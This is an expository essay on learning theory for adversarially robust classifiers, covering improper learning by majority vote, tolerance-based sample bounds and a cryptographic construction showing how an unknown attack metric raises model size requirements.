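In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) ask when a learner can find a robust classifier from random examples. They let U(x) be the set of inputs that an attacker may use in place of x, and require only that U(x) isn't empty. U(x) doesn't have to come from a similarity measure or contain x.

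Montasser and colleagues prove that if a collection of rules has a finite VC dimension, a learner with enough examples can get arbitrarily close to the robust error of the best rule in the collection, whatever U is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. For example, rules that answer "yes" above some cutoff on a line have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give one input either label but can never answer "yes" to the lower of two inputs and "no" to the higher one.

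The learner trains many rules, each on a small subset of the examples, and combines them by majority vote. U(x) may contain infinitely many inputs, but the learner only needs one representative of each group of inputs that every trained rule labels alike. It never uses the distance between two inputs.

The vote matters because a single rule from the collection may not be enough. Suppose the right output is always "yes", and each rule outputs "yes" except at a few bad points in the neighbourhoods of some inputs. A learner that must pick one rule can't determine which unseen inputs will matter, so it may choose a rule with bad points near them. But no two rules share a bad point, so a majority vote of any three is always right. Montasser and colleagues build this example with neighbourhoods from an ordinary metric, so the metric axioms don't remove the need for a vote.

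*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that one rule is enough under an extra condition on how complicated the rules' borders are, again for any U. According to the paper, most natural cases are likely to meet this condition.

Such generality may require more data. The general bound on the number of examples grows exponentially with the VC dimension. If the unspecified constant in the exponent is 1, increasing the dimension from 10 to 20 multiplies the bound by about 1,000. For linear classifiers, a finer version of the bound grows roughly with the square of the dimension.

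A metric can reduce the number of examples needed if we relax the goal slightly. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) compares a learner's errors under changes of up to r with the best rule's errors under changes of up to (1 + γ)r. Few users would care about the difference when γ is small. The number of examples needed then grows only linearly with the VC dimension, though it also depends on γ and the input dimension. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022), a similar method needed a number of examples that grows exponentially with the input dimension.

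When every training example has a robust label under the larger limit, the learner finds a rule that withstands changes of up to (1 + γ)r on the training examples. It labels a new input by taking the majority of that rule's answers within γr of it. The attacker moves the input by at most r, so by the triangle inequality every point used in the vote is within (1 + γ)r of the original input. Squared distance doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. If γ is 0.01, the two moves together can reach (1 + √0.01)² = 1.21 times r, so the comparison would need a tolerance of 21% instead of 1%.

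### When the measure is uncertain

Ashtiani and colleagues remark that a learner can't realistically know the attacker's set of changes. In *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) construct a problem in which this uncertainty makes robust classification much harder. Each input is a list of copies of its label, 0 or 1, each encrypted with a different key. A model that has a copy's key can decrypt the label, but the keys are so long that only a large model can store many of them.

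A weighted count of changed copies limits the attacker. With n copies in total, changing a protected copy adds 1 to the count, changing any other copy adds 1/n, and the count must stay below 1. The attacker can therefore replace all the unprotected copies but none of the protected ones. Each choice of protected copies gives a different measure, and all of these measures are metrics.

Suppose there are three copies and two are protected. If the defender knows which two, the model can store one of their keys and always read the right label. If the defender doesn't know, and the model has room for only one key, the defender has to guess which key to store. The attacker can find out which key the model has by altering one copy at a time and watching the model's outputs, then choose a metric that leaves that copy unprotected. A model with all three keys is safe because it can take a majority vote,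 and at least two of the three copies are right.

In Döttling and colleagues' larger example, each input has 10,000 copies and each key has 10¹⁰ bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. One key is enough if the metric is known during training, while storing every key takes 12.5 terabytes. They say that no model smaller than 2.5 · 10¹² bits withstands a metric chosen after training. But their theorem gives a higher lower bound of half the number of keys times the key size, which here is 5 · 10¹³ bits, or 6.25 terabytes.

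The proof depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it rules out only small models. It also doesn't show that natural tasks behave this way. In the constructed problem, reading one copy doesn't help with the others, whereas the features of a photograph are related, and robustness to one kind of change can carry over to another. For instance, Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual training gave networks moderate protection against four kinds of attack they hadn't been trained on.
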